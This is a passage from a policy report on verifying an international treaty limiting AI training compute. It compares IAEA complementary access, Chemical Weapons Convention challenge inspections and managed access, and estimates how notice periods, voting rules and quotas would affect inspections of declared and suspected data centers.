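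*States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017) adds that these places can include military facilities. If a state refuses access, the IAEA's Director General can call for a special inspection, an older procedure that may need the Board of Governors' approval.

The rule in the last row covers the case closest to a suspected data center, but it would work badly there. At a place the state never declared, inspectors have to take samples first, because they can settle their question by testing for uranium dust without touring the building. Computing leaves no dust to sample, so inspectors at a data center have to start by looking around.

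The right to offer another place has the same weakness. A state that cannot open an undeclared place must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA without delay, at an adjacent location or in some other way. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, report that the negotiators understood this phrase as a serious obligation. An adjacent field can be a fair substitute when inspectors are looking for uranium, because particles drift. But inspectors would learn almost nothing about a hidden data center from the warehouse next to it, unless the two buildings shared a power line.

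The protocol also forbids the IAEA to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors cannot simply work through a state's list of buildings. A chip agency should not copy this wording, because a government could argue that it rules out choosing visits by lottery. The agency would want to choose some visits that way, since an operator who cannot predict a visit has to be ready for one every day. The rule for the IAEA's unannounced routine visits is a better model because those visits follow the principle of random sampling.

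Xinhua reported nearly 3,000 IAEA field verifications in 2025. That total includes routine inspections and checks of building designs as well as complementary access, so it is only an upper limit on the number of short-notice visits.

### The two notice periods

The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons and a list of planned activities. Visits take place during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. If the visit concerns a question or inconsistency, the IAEA must first let the state explain, unless it believes the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

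The two-hour rule applies only when inspectors are already on a nuclear site for a routine inspection or a design check and want to see another building there. The host may have known for a week that they were coming. The notice can be less than two hours in exceptional circumstances, and Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the IAEA alone decides what counts as exceptional. One of the negotiators' examples was an inspector seeing something on the site that he does not understand.

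Honest hosts have practical reasons to want some warning. The officials who escort inspectors may not have keys to every building, and the person who does may be at home. Data center owners have a similar problem if they rent out locked cages to customers and cannot open them. But the delay can be short. In field trials before the protocol, inspectors who asked to see another place on a site got in within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases.

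Hosts also use the notice period to protect secrets. Under an American regulation, *Section 784.4*, the government passes the IAEA's notice to the owner as soon as possible and may send an advance team, at its own expense, to help the owner find any national security information and export-controlled technology before the inspectors arrive. An owner could also use those 24 hours to hide evidence from the inspectors.

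### How large a cluster could finish first

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. At that speed, the time that N chips need to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP is:

time in seconds = 10²⁴ ÷ (10¹⁵ × N) = 10⁹ ÷ N

Dividing 10⁹ by a notice period in seconds gives the smallest number of chips that could start and finish a prohibited run before inspectors arrive. The same method works for the MIRI draft's two lower limits.

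| Notice | Where this period comes from | H100s to reach 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | H100s to reach 10²³ FLOP (limit on further training) | H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP (prohibition begins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Complementary access during another inspection | 1,390 | 13,900 | 139,000 |
| 24 hours | Other complementary access | 116 | 1,160 | 11,600 |
| 120 hours | Routine visits to some chemical plants | 23 | 230 | 2,300 |
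| 24 days | Longest dispute over access under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 5 | 48 | 480 |

By this measure, 24 hours is too much notice for any large AI data center. In that time, the declared site with 100,000 H100s could complete eight prohibited runs, and the suspected site with 10,000 could almost complete one. Two hours is short enough for both sites, but only narrowly for the larger one, which could complete a run in less than three hours.

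The assumed speed is optimistic. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which would make every chip count in the table 2.5 times as large. At that speed, 24 hours' notice would be too long for sites with more than about 29,000 chips.

Most of the other errors in the table make it too reassuring. A violator would not wait for a notice before starting to train. If the notice arrives at a random moment during a run, the chance that the run ends before the inspectors arrive is the notice period divided by the length of the run. A run on 10,000 chips takes 28 hours, so that chance is 86 percent with a day's notice and 7 percent with two hours'. On 1,000 chips, it is 9 percent with a day's notice and less than 1 percent with two hours'.

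The operator can also stop the run and finish it elsewhere. A saved copy of a model with 100 billion parameters, including everything needed to resume training, might take up only 1.5 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could send in two minutes.

Much of the delay comes before the agency gives notice, because someone has to spot an odd power reading, rule out a faulty meter and decide to send a team. If the agency asked the state for an explanation, waited the five days that the MIRI draft allows for a reply, and then gave 24 hours' notice, a prohibited run could finish in the meantime on about 1,900 chips. With two hours' notice instead, the run would need about 2,300. A two-hour rule therefore does little to help an agency interrupt training if it takes a week to decide on a visit.

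Limiting visits to working hours, as the protocol does, would be a serious mistake in a chip treaty. The 64 hours between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday are enough for about 4,300 H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP without any risk of a visit.

### What evidence survives the wait

Nuclear inspectors can give a day's notice and still find evidence because uranium is very hard to clean up. The IAEA (2025) reports that inspectors used complementary access at three undeclared sites in Iran, Turquzabad in 2019 and Varamin and Marivan in 2020. The head of the IAEA told its Board that they had found man-made uranium particles at all three. The IAEA has linked Varamin to a nuclear program that ended in the early 2000s, so the particles there had probably lasted more than 15 years.

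The most informative evidence at a data center is also the quickest to erase. A chip loses the contents of its working memory when the power goes off. Overwriting a one-terabyte model at five gigabytes per second takes a little over three minutes, and if the disk is encrypted, the operator only has to destroy the key. Logs are smaller, so they take even less time to overwrite. No practical notice period can protect this evidence, since even the 15 minutes' notice given in the field trials would be enough time to delete it.

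Hashes can partly solve this problem at declared sites. If the agency already holds a record's hash and the operator can no longer produce the record, inspectors know that it is missing and which machine and hour it concerned, but not what it contained. A disk failure would leave the same gap, so the treaty would have to require backups. The agency will have no hashes from machines that the operator never declared.

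Servers take longer to remove. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms. If two people need half an hour to disconnect one and load it onto a truck, removing the 1,250 servers at the suspected site would take one pair 625 hours. With 24 hours' notice, 27 pairs working without a break could empty the building. With two hours' notice, it would take 313 pairs, more people than could easily fit inside. Emptying the declared data center in 24 hours would take at least 261 pairs.

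Three servers are enough to count as a covered chip cluster, and two people with a van could remove them in an hour and a half. Two hours' notice is therefore too much for the smallest sites. At the largest sites, a day's notice is too much because a training run can finish in that time.

Cables and network switches are nearly as easy to remove as servers, but an operator in a hurry would probably leave some behind. The number of fibers running to each empty rack, and the type of socket at the end, would suggest what kind of machine had stood there. Heavy power equipment is the hardest to hide. A 10-megawatt supply needs transformers and switchgear that weigh many tons, which a crew could not remove overnight without attracting attention. Large transformers also stay warm for some hours after the load drops, so inspectors who arrive quickly can tell that a supposedly idle hall was recently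 busy. The owner may say that the equipment served a cryptocurrency mine, and inspectors could not disprove that from the transformers alone.

Some of the best evidence is outside the building, in the electricity company's records. If the company records its customers' use every 15 minutes, its files will show a load of 10 megawatts for 28 hours, even if the operator has deleted its own records. In a country where the state controls the electricity company, the agency would need its own meter on the line. This meter would also record any change in the site's load after the agency gave notice. A drop of several megawatts ten minutes after the notice arrives is a good reason to question the staff, though the operator will have had some time to coach them.

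### What a short-notice visit can prove

A short-notice visit can prove that hardware is present. If inspectors find 400 unregistered chips, or a cable that bypasses the bandwidth limit, they have direct evidence of a violation and do not need to know what the chips were computing. A visit can also resolve many suspicions that have innocent explanations, for example by showing that a new building inside the fence is a canteen.

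Short-notice visits are much less likely to coincide with a training run than with the long-term presence of hidden chips. Suppose the agency visits each site at random twice a year on average. A run on 1,000 hidden chips lasts less than 12 days, and the chance that a visit falls within it is about 6 percent. A run on 10,000 chips finishes sooner, so the chance drops to about 0.6 percent. Hidden chips that stay in the building all year have an 86 percent chance of being there during at least one visit. Random visits therefore deter operators from keeping undeclared hardware at declared sites far more than they deter any single run.

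If 20.2 million frontier AI chips were all at sites of 100,000 chips each, visiting every site twice a year would take about 400 visits. That is far fewer than the IAEA's 3,000 field verifications, although each visit would need a larger team.

Finding no servers at a site is weaker evidence than finding some, because the operator may have removed them before inspectors arrived. If the operator had 24 hours' notice, inspectors who find no servers cannot tell whether there were ever any. If it had two hours, they can be fairly confident that it did not remove a large cluster, but it may have removed a small one.

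### A clause for the MIRI draft

The November 2025 MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has no separate power for short-notice visits. It provides for continuous monitoring of declared sites and challenge inspections of suspected ones. For visits that fall between the two, it refers only to timely access and doesn't set a number of hours. An operator could call a three-day wait timely, and the technical body would have no rule to cite against it.

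The gap matters less while inspectors live at a site and can walk into any hall. But if sensors replaced them, as Scher and colleagues hope, somebody would have to respond when a sensor failed or raised an alarm. Challenge inspections are poorly suited to dealing with a broken camera, because they need the Executive Council's approval and amount to an accusation.

A clause on short-notice visits would have to settle at least the following points:

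- The Director-General orders a visit, either by lottery or to settle a written question, and the council does not vote on it. Otherwise the vote itself would give the host a warning.
- Inspectors may enter every room inside the fence of a declared site, including customers' locked cages, and any nearby building that shares its power supply or a direct fiber link. The owner must keep keys to all of them on the premises.
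- The agency gives two hours' notice at any time of day or night, and 15 minutes' if inspectors are already on the site. The clock starts when the notice reaches an office that the state keeps staffed around the clock.
- Once the notice arrives, nobody may move hardware off the site or delete records, and the agency may watch the gates and the power meter to make sure.
- Inspectors may look, count, read serial numbers, follow cables, compare records with their hashes, question staff and apply seals. If the host has a good reason to keep them out of a room, it must answer the question some other way the same day, and another building does not count as a substitute.
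- The state may itself invite a visit to clear up a suspicion, as it can under the Additional Protocol.
- Each site has a yearly limit on visits by lottery, but visits to settle a question do not count toward it.

Two hours' notice is only possible if the inspectors are already in the country. Scher and colleagues would allow a 12-hour journey from an airport, and that journey alone is long enough for about 23,000 H100s to finish a prohibited run. Under the older safeguards agreements, the IAEA also has to say in advance when and where inspectors from abroad will arrive. An AI compute agency would therefore need permanent offices near the main groups of data centers, with staff who already have visas and the host country's acceptance.

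Operators would object most to the ban on deleting records, because a busy data center deletes temporary files all the time. The clause could limit the ban to logs and saved models. A complete halt to computing would be simpler to police, and for two hours it might be affordable. If the declared data center's $3 billion of chips last four years, two idle hours would waste about $170,000 of their value. For a hospital or a bank that relies on the site, though, the interruption could cost far more.

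The reporting deadlines would also have to be much shorter than the nuclear ones. The IAEA has 60 days to tell a state what its inspectors did during complementary access, and 30 days from establishing any results to report them. Fewer than 200 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 60 days. A chip agency would have to report its first findings within a day or two, while it could still seal the racks or have the power switched off.

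To accept short-notice visits, China would have to concede more than it has conceded to the IAEA. Its version of the Additional Protocol gives inspectors no physical access to any facility, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

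## Challenge inspections of suspected sites

The agency would need a challenge inspection to enter a building that a state has never reported, such as the suspected site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, because short-notice visits cover only declared sites and their immediate neighbors. Another party to the treaty would request the inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed challenge inspection procedure in force, and the MIRI draft uses it as a model.

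### From request to entry under the chemical treaty

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any party request an inspection of any place under another party's control. Part X of the Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the deadlines, in hours. Both texts are on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

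The requesting government writes to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council of 41 governments at the same time. It names the state to be inspected, the airport or port where inspectors will arrive, the type and size of the site, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion. It can withhold the site's exact location until the Director-General has to pass it on, at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.

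The council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes three quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the requesting nor the suspected state may vote. If both sit on the council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them do not vote to stop it. Preparations continue while the council deliberates.

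The Director-General chooses the inspectors, who cannot be nationals of the requesting state or the host state. The requesting state may propose an observer. The host can refuse the observer, but the final report must mention the refusal.

Once the inspectors land, the host has 24 hours to accept the perimeter that the requesting state drew around the site or to propose another. The host's alternative must enclose the whole requested area. The host must bring the inspectors to one of the two perimeters within 36 hours of their landing. If the host and the inspectors still disagree, they can negotiate there for another 72 hours, after which the host's perimeter becomes final.

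The host cannot use this dispute to exclude a building permanently, because it must eventually give access within both lines. However, a wider perimeter could help someone hide a data center. Workers could carry servers into a neighboring warehouse without crossing the line, and inspectors would have more rooms to search in the same time.

Twelve hours after the inspectors land, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave the requested area. Inspectors begin their own monitoring when they reach the perimeter. They can film the exits and inspect departing vehicles, but they may not search people or private cars. The exemption for private cars matters more for AI chips than for chemical reactors, because 17 H100 modules would fit in a car's trunk.

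The host must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of landing. They then have 84 hours inside, unless the host agrees to more. The inspectors negotiate with the host over how much they see, and the host may cover sensitive equipment. The inspectors send the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base and a final one within 30 days of the inspection. The council then considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. A state that abused this right may have to pay some of the costs.

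The table shows the latest time allowed for each step, assuming the minimum 12 hours' notice.

| Step | Undeclared site | Most declared chemical sites |
|---|---|---|
| Host learns the location | 0 hours | 0 hours |
| Inspectors land | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Host starts recording departing vehicles | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Inspectors reach the perimeter and watch the exits | 48 hours | 36 hours |
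| Inspectors enter | 120 hours | 39 hours |
| Inspection ends | 204 hours | 123 hours |

A state can therefore lawfully keep inspectors out of an undeclared building for five days after it learns which building they want to see. At most declared sites it has to let them in after 39 hours, so a state gains more than three days by not declaring a site.

### Why no state has requested one

No party has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, even though the United States, for one, has accused Russia, Iran and Syria of violations. States have only rehearsed the procedure in exercises.

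Syria is strong evidence that the threat of an inspection has not been enough to deter cheating. OPCW investigators concluded that its forces used chemical weapons several times after it joined the convention in 2013. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after the attack on Douma on April 7, 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead, and questions their choice of one target.

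One explanation is that governments fear making an accusation that inspectors then fail to confirm. The requesting state would be embarrassed, and a guilty state could claim that the inspectors had cleared it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a site is illegal, and that a violator with five days' warning has a 60 percent chance of removing the evidence. If inspectors find nothing, the probability that the site was illegal falls only to 38 percent. If a shorter warning cuts the violator's chance to 10 percent, the same result lowers the probability to 9 percent. The treaty's long delays therefore make it riskier to request an inspection and make a failure to find evidence less informative.

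Fear of retaliation may also deter states from requesting inspections. An accused state can respond by requesting an inspection of a pharmaceutical plant or a defense laboratory in the accuser's country. This risk matters most to powerful states, which have the most secrets to protect and are also the most likely to have the intelligence needed for a well-founded request.

A request may also expose intelligence sources, since it has to include "all appropriate information" and goes to 41 governments. The requesting state has some discretion over what to include, so a satellite picture might be enough. But if the lead came from an informant, just naming the building could put that person in danger.

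Another explanation is that states had other ways to get answers, and the Syrian case supports this most directly. A party can demand clarification from another within ten days, and the council can have experts examine the matter. In Syria, the OPCW had been sending fact-finding missions since 2014 with the government's consent, and one was already on its way to Douma when the missiles struck. Such missions do not explain why no government requested an inspection in disputes where the accused state denied everything.

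Because there are no requests to compare, nobody knows how much each explanation matters. Under a chip treaty, the main worries would probably be retaliation and inconclusive results, because the United States and China both have many sensitive data centers and servers are easy to move. The longer challenge inspections go unused, the more provocative the first request becomes. A chip treaty could reduce this problem by requiring each major party to host a few challenge inspections in its first year, before there is a serious dispute.

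### Votes, quotas and North Korea's refusal

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, reverses the chemical treaty's voting rule. At least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council must approve an inspection, and the council has 96 hours to decide. This means 22 governments can prevent an inspection by abstaining to stay out of a dispute. Under the chemical treaty, the same abstentions would allow the inspection to go ahead.

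In the nuclear safeguards system, the IAEA itself can seek a special inspection if a state's information and the results of routine inspections are inadequate. If the state objects, the IAEA's Board of Governors can decide that access is urgent and essential. The IAEA turned to this procedure after the 1991 Gulf War. Rosenthal and colleagues recount that Iraq had pursued part of its secret weapons program in buildings next to ones the IAEA was inspecting.

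North Korea was the hardest test of the IAEA's power to request special inspections. In 1992 the IAEA analyzed samples that suggested North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. American satellite images showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from the separation. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

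On April 1 the Board found North Korea in noncompliance by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against, and referred the case to the UN Security Council. The Security Council urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June without granting the special inspection, and it tested a nuclear device in 2006.

Scher and colleagues cite this case as a precedent for an agency acting on intelligence from its member states. It also shows that a voting rule can achieve little on its own. The Board could act over China's objection because it did not need consensus, but it could not get inspectors into the two sites. The vote did turn a technical suspicion into a formal finding that other governments could act on.

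A quota lets each side carry out a fixed number of inspections without a vote. In the 1963 test-ban talks, according to War on the Rocks, Moscow offered a quota of three a year and Washington asked for seven. Suppose seismographs recorded 100 ambiguous tremors in a year and one was a secret test. Three inspections chosen at random would have a 3 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7 percent chance. Either quota would have been useful only if other evidence had first narrowed the list of tremors.

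| Procedure | What an inspection needs | What the suspected state needs to stop it lawfully |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical treaty | A valid request | 31 of 41 council votes, not including its own |
| Test-ban treaty | 30 of 51 council votes | 22 members who vote against or abstain |
| IAEA special inspection | A decision by the IAEA, and a Board majority if the state objects | Half of the Board's votes |
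| Annual quota | A request within the quota | Nothing, until the quota runs out |
| MIRI draft | Consensus of the Executive Council | One council member's veto |

### Article X of the MIRI draft

In the MIRI draft, a challenge inspection requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities". The draft defines these as activities that substantially increase the risk that someone creates superintelligence, but it does not say what makes information credible. The information may come from a party or from the technical body's Information Consolidation division, which collects intelligence and whistleblower reports. The Executive Council can then ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter. It has no deadline, so it can block an inspection by never deciding. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead even if that treaty's council has not decided.

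Under the draft, the host must give access within 24 hours after the council calls for an inspection. In the meantime, others may watch the site, and "officials from a Party" may inspect people and vehicles leaving it. This is stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which exempts people and private cars from exit searches. But the wording does not rule out the host's own officials, so a government that is hiding chips could carry out the exit inspections itself. The draft also sets no rules on where the perimeter runs, how long inspectors may stay or when they must report.

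Under the MIRI draft, the inspected and requesting parties must both approve the inspectors, and the technical body keeps lists of acceptable people. If the inspected party can withdraw its approval after learning of the request, it gains a second veto, even if it has no seat on the council. The Chemical Weapons Convention prevents this by allowing states to object to inspectors only before they receive notice of an inspection. The MIRI draft should include the same rule.

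The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in one party's territory. The INF Treaty also gave each side 20 short-notice inspections a year at first. Those required no vote but were limited to listed sites. Whether 20 is enough depends on the quality of the leads. If intelligence services find 100 suspicious buildings in one country and cannot rank them, each building has a 20 percent chance of being inspected that year. A state that has already had 20 inspections also knows that it faces no more until the year ends, since only a consensus of the council can raise the limit. It would help to let unused inspections carry over to the next year and to exempt inspections that uncover a violation from the limit.

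Article XI provides a way to raise a concern without demanding an inspection. The accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. If the matter remains unresolved, the other party can go to the council and request a challenge inspection. The draft does not specify whether a party must take these steps before requesting an inspection. The chemical treaty encourages parties to consult each other but states that doing so does not limit their right to request an inspection. A chip treaty should do the same, because a request for an explanation also alerts a violator, who could then start removing hardware.

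MIRI's May 2026 summary describes challenge inspections as short-notice examinations of "covered facilities", whereas the draft refers to "suspected sites". Negotiators should keep the draft's wording. Under the summary's wording, a government could argue that a building it never declared is not a covered facility and that inspectors have no right to enter it.

### Can intelligence make up for the veto?

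The United States and China can veto inspections on their own territory or an ally's, while other parties have no vote even on inspections of their own sites. The inspection power is therefore weakest in the two countries that lead in AI. Scher and colleagues defend the council's structure as a reflection of geopolitical realities, and it is hard to imagine either government giving up all control over who enters its military sites.

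The draft partly compensates by having the United States and China each run an independent verification program that builds on its existing intelligence services. The technical body must give both countries all its information. The parties also promise not to interfere with each other's national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence, or deliberately hide activities from them. The draft protects whistleblowers from retaliation and offers them and their families asylum.

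Intelligence alone may be enough for the largest data centers, but it is much less likely to be enough for a suspected site that could pass for a cryptocurrency mine from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that satellite images would be especially helpful in combination with inspections of suspect sites. It also warns that inspections would struggle to find data centers that are underwater or otherwise well hidden. Intelligence can therefore direct inspectors to a building, but it often cannot replace the inspection.

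Secret evidence is also difficult to share. If the United States says it has found a hidden cluster and China denies it, Japan or Brazil may have no way to judge who is right. A report from inspectors both sides had approved would be more credible.

Blocking an inspection of one's own site looks suspicious. Independent intelligence makes the veto less useful to a violator, because under Article XII a party with credible evidence of a serious violation can respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or a military strike. The threat of this response might persuade a government to let inspectors in. But intelligence also makes a veto more dangerous when there is no violation. A government might block an inspection to protect a secret military computer that has nothing to do with AI, and its rival could not tell whether it was hiding a violation. The two countries would then be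 closer to a confrontation, with no neutral finding to settle the question.

### Other voting rules and their costs

The simplest reform would prevent a suspected state from voting on its own inspection. In a two-member council, its rival would then decide alone. The United States and China could each inspect the other up to 20 times a year on any pretext, and both would worry about espionage.

The chemical treaty's rule would also need changes. If the United States requested an inspection in China, neither could vote, so a council made up of only those two could not stop an abusive request. Enlarging the council would not fully solve this. With 15 members, blocking a request would take 12 votes, three quarters of the total, and only 13 members could vote. Drafters could instead require three quarters of eligible members, which would be 10 of the 13.

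A council of 15 that decides by simple majority, like the one in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, could approve an inspection with eight votes. Under this rule, smaller governments would have to side openly with the United States or China, either of which could threaten their trade. The requesting state would also have to show its evidence to many more governments, which increases the risk that someone warns the site's owner.

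If the Director-General decided, fewer people would see the evidence, and the council could still stop a request it considered abusive. However, challenge inspections would have to be exempt from the American and Chinese vetoes over the technical body's decisions. Both governments might resist that exemption as strongly as losing their votes on the council.

A small quota with voting is probably the best compromise. The United States and China could each have, say, five veto-proof inspections a year on the other's territory, and further inspections would need the council's approval. The quota would limit opportunities for spying and force each side to save its inspections for its best leads. Five inspections would be too few to search a large country, but a violator could no longer count on its own government to block every visit.

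### The suspected site under both procedures

Suppose the suspected site is in China and the United States has satellite images and an informant's report. Under the chemical treaty's rules, China would have no vote, and the inspection would go ahead unless 31 other governments stopped it. Under the MIRI draft, China could block the inspection. A host country without a council seat could not, and the council could decide before telling it.

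The table assumes that China agrees to the inspection and learns of the suspicion at the start, and that the council under the MIRI draft takes a day to decide. Each column gives the latest time the rules allow, except that officials under the draft are ready to check the exits as soon as the council decides.

| | Chemical treaty | MIRI draft, direct request | MIRI draft, clarification first |
|---|---|---|---|
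| Outsiders start checking the exits | 48 hours | 24 hours | 144 hours |
| Inspectors enter | 120 hours | 48 hours | 168 hours |
| Prohibited runs of 10²⁴ FLOP the site could complete before entry | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Pairs of workers needed to remove all 1,250 servers before exit checks | 14 | 27 | 5 |

The direct route in the MIRI draft is the fastest of the three if China agrees to it. The clarification steps remove this advantage because they give the owner six days before anyone checks the exits. In that time, ten people could empty the building at half an hour per server.

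If the servers are still at the undeclared site, their presence alone proves a violation of the MIRI draft. If recording each server took ten minutes, six inspectors could record all 1,250 in about 35 hours each. The 84 hours that the chemical treaty allows would be enough, but its 30 days for a final report would be far too long. Chips left running could complete another 25 prohibited runs in that time, so inspectors would need the authority to have the chips switched off on the day they found them.

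## Managed access and the protection of secrets

Inspectors may come across things that the host has good reason to keep secret. A single data center can hold bank records, the parameters of a company's most valuable model and a military intelligence system. The usual compromise in arms control is managed access, under which the host may limit what inspectors see and record but must still help them determine whether it has complied.

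### Two versions of the bargain

Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex sets out managed access for challenge inspections (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may protect national security and confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, but it may not use these rights to conceal a violation. If it keeps inspectors away from a room or object, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show in another way that it is unrelated to the suspected violation.

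Article 7 of the Additional Protocol lets a state ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety or physical security requirements, or to stop the spread of information that could help others build nuclear weapons. However, these arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from carrying out "activities necessary to provide credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

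The two rules lead to different results when the host's best effort is not good enough. A host can meet its duty under the chemical treaty and still leave inspectors unsure what is behind a door, whereas under Article 7 the IAEA can insist on seeing more. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude from the negotiating record that the host decides which information is commercially sensitive, while the IAEA decides which activities are necessary. Greece wanted the text to state the IAEA's power to decide this, but the chairman thought everyone already understood it. Drafters of a chip treaty should state the equivalent power explicitly, because a government in a dispute will rely on the text.

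The negotiators mainly disagreed about the grounds for managed access. Germany proposed protecting "classified" information, and the Netherlands replied that a state could then classify whatever it wanted to hide. Australia suggested "national security" but later objected that the phrase was open to various interpretations. The final text uses neither term. Germany did secure protection for uranium enrichment centrifuge designs, which an inspector could help to spread. AI training code needs similar protection because it is a trade secret and could help another country break a halt treaty.

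### Covers, blank screens and random choice

The chemical treaty lists several techniques that a host may use. *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hirsch, 2004) mentions two of them, turning off computers and covering equipment, as options under the nuclear protocol too. The table adds a possible data center version of each technique and a way to abuse it.

| Technique | Use at a data center | What it could hide |
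|---|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers | Take away customer lists and network diagrams | The schedule of a secret run |
| Cover equipment | Hang cloth over labels and storage units | Extra chips or cables |
| Log off computers | Blank the screens in the control room | A training job in progress |
| Let inspectors choose some rooms at random | Open a fixed number of rooms or locked cages | A violation in the other rooms |
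| Limit samples and instruments | Use a meter that shows only whether use exceeded a limit | Anything the meter cannot detect |
| Admit only one inspector | Send one person into a military hall | Something that a specialist in another field would notice |

Logging off computers causes a special problem at data centers. Computers are usually incidental to what inspectors are looking for at a chemical plant, but at a data center they are the main evidence, and switching them off would erase part of it. A chip treaty should therefore let hosts blank screens but not shut down servers.

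Before states adopted the protocol, the IAEA held field trials of one part of managed access, in which states marked in advance the places where they might want restrictions. South Africa had objected that no state could keep such a list up to date for every building. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the IAEA's staff reported that states in the trials had used the procedure easily and that it had helped to avoid surprises. The final text makes advance marking optional. The IAEA did not yet have its new powers, so the trials depended on cooperative hosts and are weak evidence of how a host with something to hide would behave.

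Marking sensitive rooms in advance would be more useful for data centers, because the agency could bring the right instruments. It would also make it harder for an operator to claim that a room holds secrets just after inspectors have chosen it.

### How the United States narrowed access at home

A state can also restrict inspectors through its own version of an agreement and its own laws. The United States argued against a long list of grounds for managed access in the model protocol, but its own protocol goes further than that list. It excludes activities of direct national security significance, along with the places and information associated with them. It also allows managed access for national security reasons, which the model text does not.

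In 2002 Kenneth Brill, the American ambassador to the IAEA, explained in a letter how his government would use these rights. According to Hirsch, Brill called the exclusion a "unilateral prerogative" that nobody could challenge or review, and announced "full and repeated use" of it. The United States would declare only activities that it could open up enough for the IAEA to verify, and would bar environmental sampling at specific locations in its current and former nuclear weapons complex. When the Senate approved the protocol in 2004, it required the government to follow the letter's principles. It also wanted security assessments of vulnerable sites within 180 days.

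Linton Brooks, who then ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, assured senators that the national security exclusion was "not a national inconvenience exception", but no outsider can check how the government applies it. The IAEA can tolerate this because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons. Inspection access there was mainly meant to help the IAEA develop techniques for use in other countries. Between 1980 and 2004, the agency carried out only 18 inspections in the United States, although the government had made more than 250 facilities eligible. A halt treaty would ban the same training runs in the United States as everywhere else, so a similar exclusion would remove checks in one of the two countries where they matter most.

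Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for complementary access*, the notice that the government passes to a site's owner must include the purpose of the visit, the planned activities, the inspectors' names and the basis for choosing the site. At a data center, revealing why the site was chosen could expose an informant. Unless the protocol requires otherwise, inspectors may not examine several kinds of data, including research, personnel, pricing and most sales data. A chip treaty with the same rule would have to name training code and chip purchases explicitly, or operators could withhold both.

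The law also lets a court warrant set the scope of a visit. Hirsch describes the procedure in a 2003 bill that Congress did not pass. Officials would first ask for the owner's consent and, if the owner refused, ask a judge for an administrative search warrant, which authorizes an inspection without a criminal investigation. They would need either evidence of a reporting failure or a selection plan based on neutral criteria, such as, probably, a lottery. Hirsch thought it might be difficult to get a warrant within 24 hours, so getting one within two hours would be harder still. But by 2004 only one operator had refused consent in hundreds of chemical inspections of American private industry. A government could avoid most of the problem by making consent to inspections a condition of permission to run a large data center.

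The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and it bars sending samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. If a test result is in dispute, other governments therefore have to rely on analysis done in the United States. The Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999) contains the government's proposed rules for taking samples under the act.

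The MIRI draft's ban on removing data from monitored training sites would require inspectors to do their analysis in the building. When the IAEA collects environmental samples, it takes one for itself, one for the state and one as a control in case of contamination or disagreement. A chip agency could likewise seal a copy of a disputed record in the building for a second team to examine.

### A managed visit to a mixed data center

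Suppose the declared data center with 100,000 H100s serves three kinds of users: ordinary cloud customers, an AI company that trains and runs models, and the military, which analyzes satellite images there. The table shows one way to divide the visit. It uses the computing speed Scher and colleagues assume.

| | Cloud customers | AI company | Military |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 70,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 |
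| Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 hours | 11 hours | 56 hours |
| What the host covers or removes | Customers' names | Notes and model designs | Labels, storage units and outside connections |
| Hardware that inspectors check | Random racks | Random racks | 5 of 25 rooms, chosen on arrival |
| How they check its use | Job logs and re-runs | Job logs, re-runs and code for monitored training | Sealed meters that give a yes or no |

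In data halls that serve cloud customers, the operator can replace customers' names in the logs with codes. Inspectors can then add up the chip time without learning which customer ran which job. If a job looks suspicious, they can ask the operator to identify the customer who ran it and leave the rest anonymous.

Covers are less useful at the AI company, because the code that inspectors need to see may itself be secret. Inspectors could use a computer inside the building to read the code for monitored runs while company staff watched. They would not need the code that the company uses only to run existing models.

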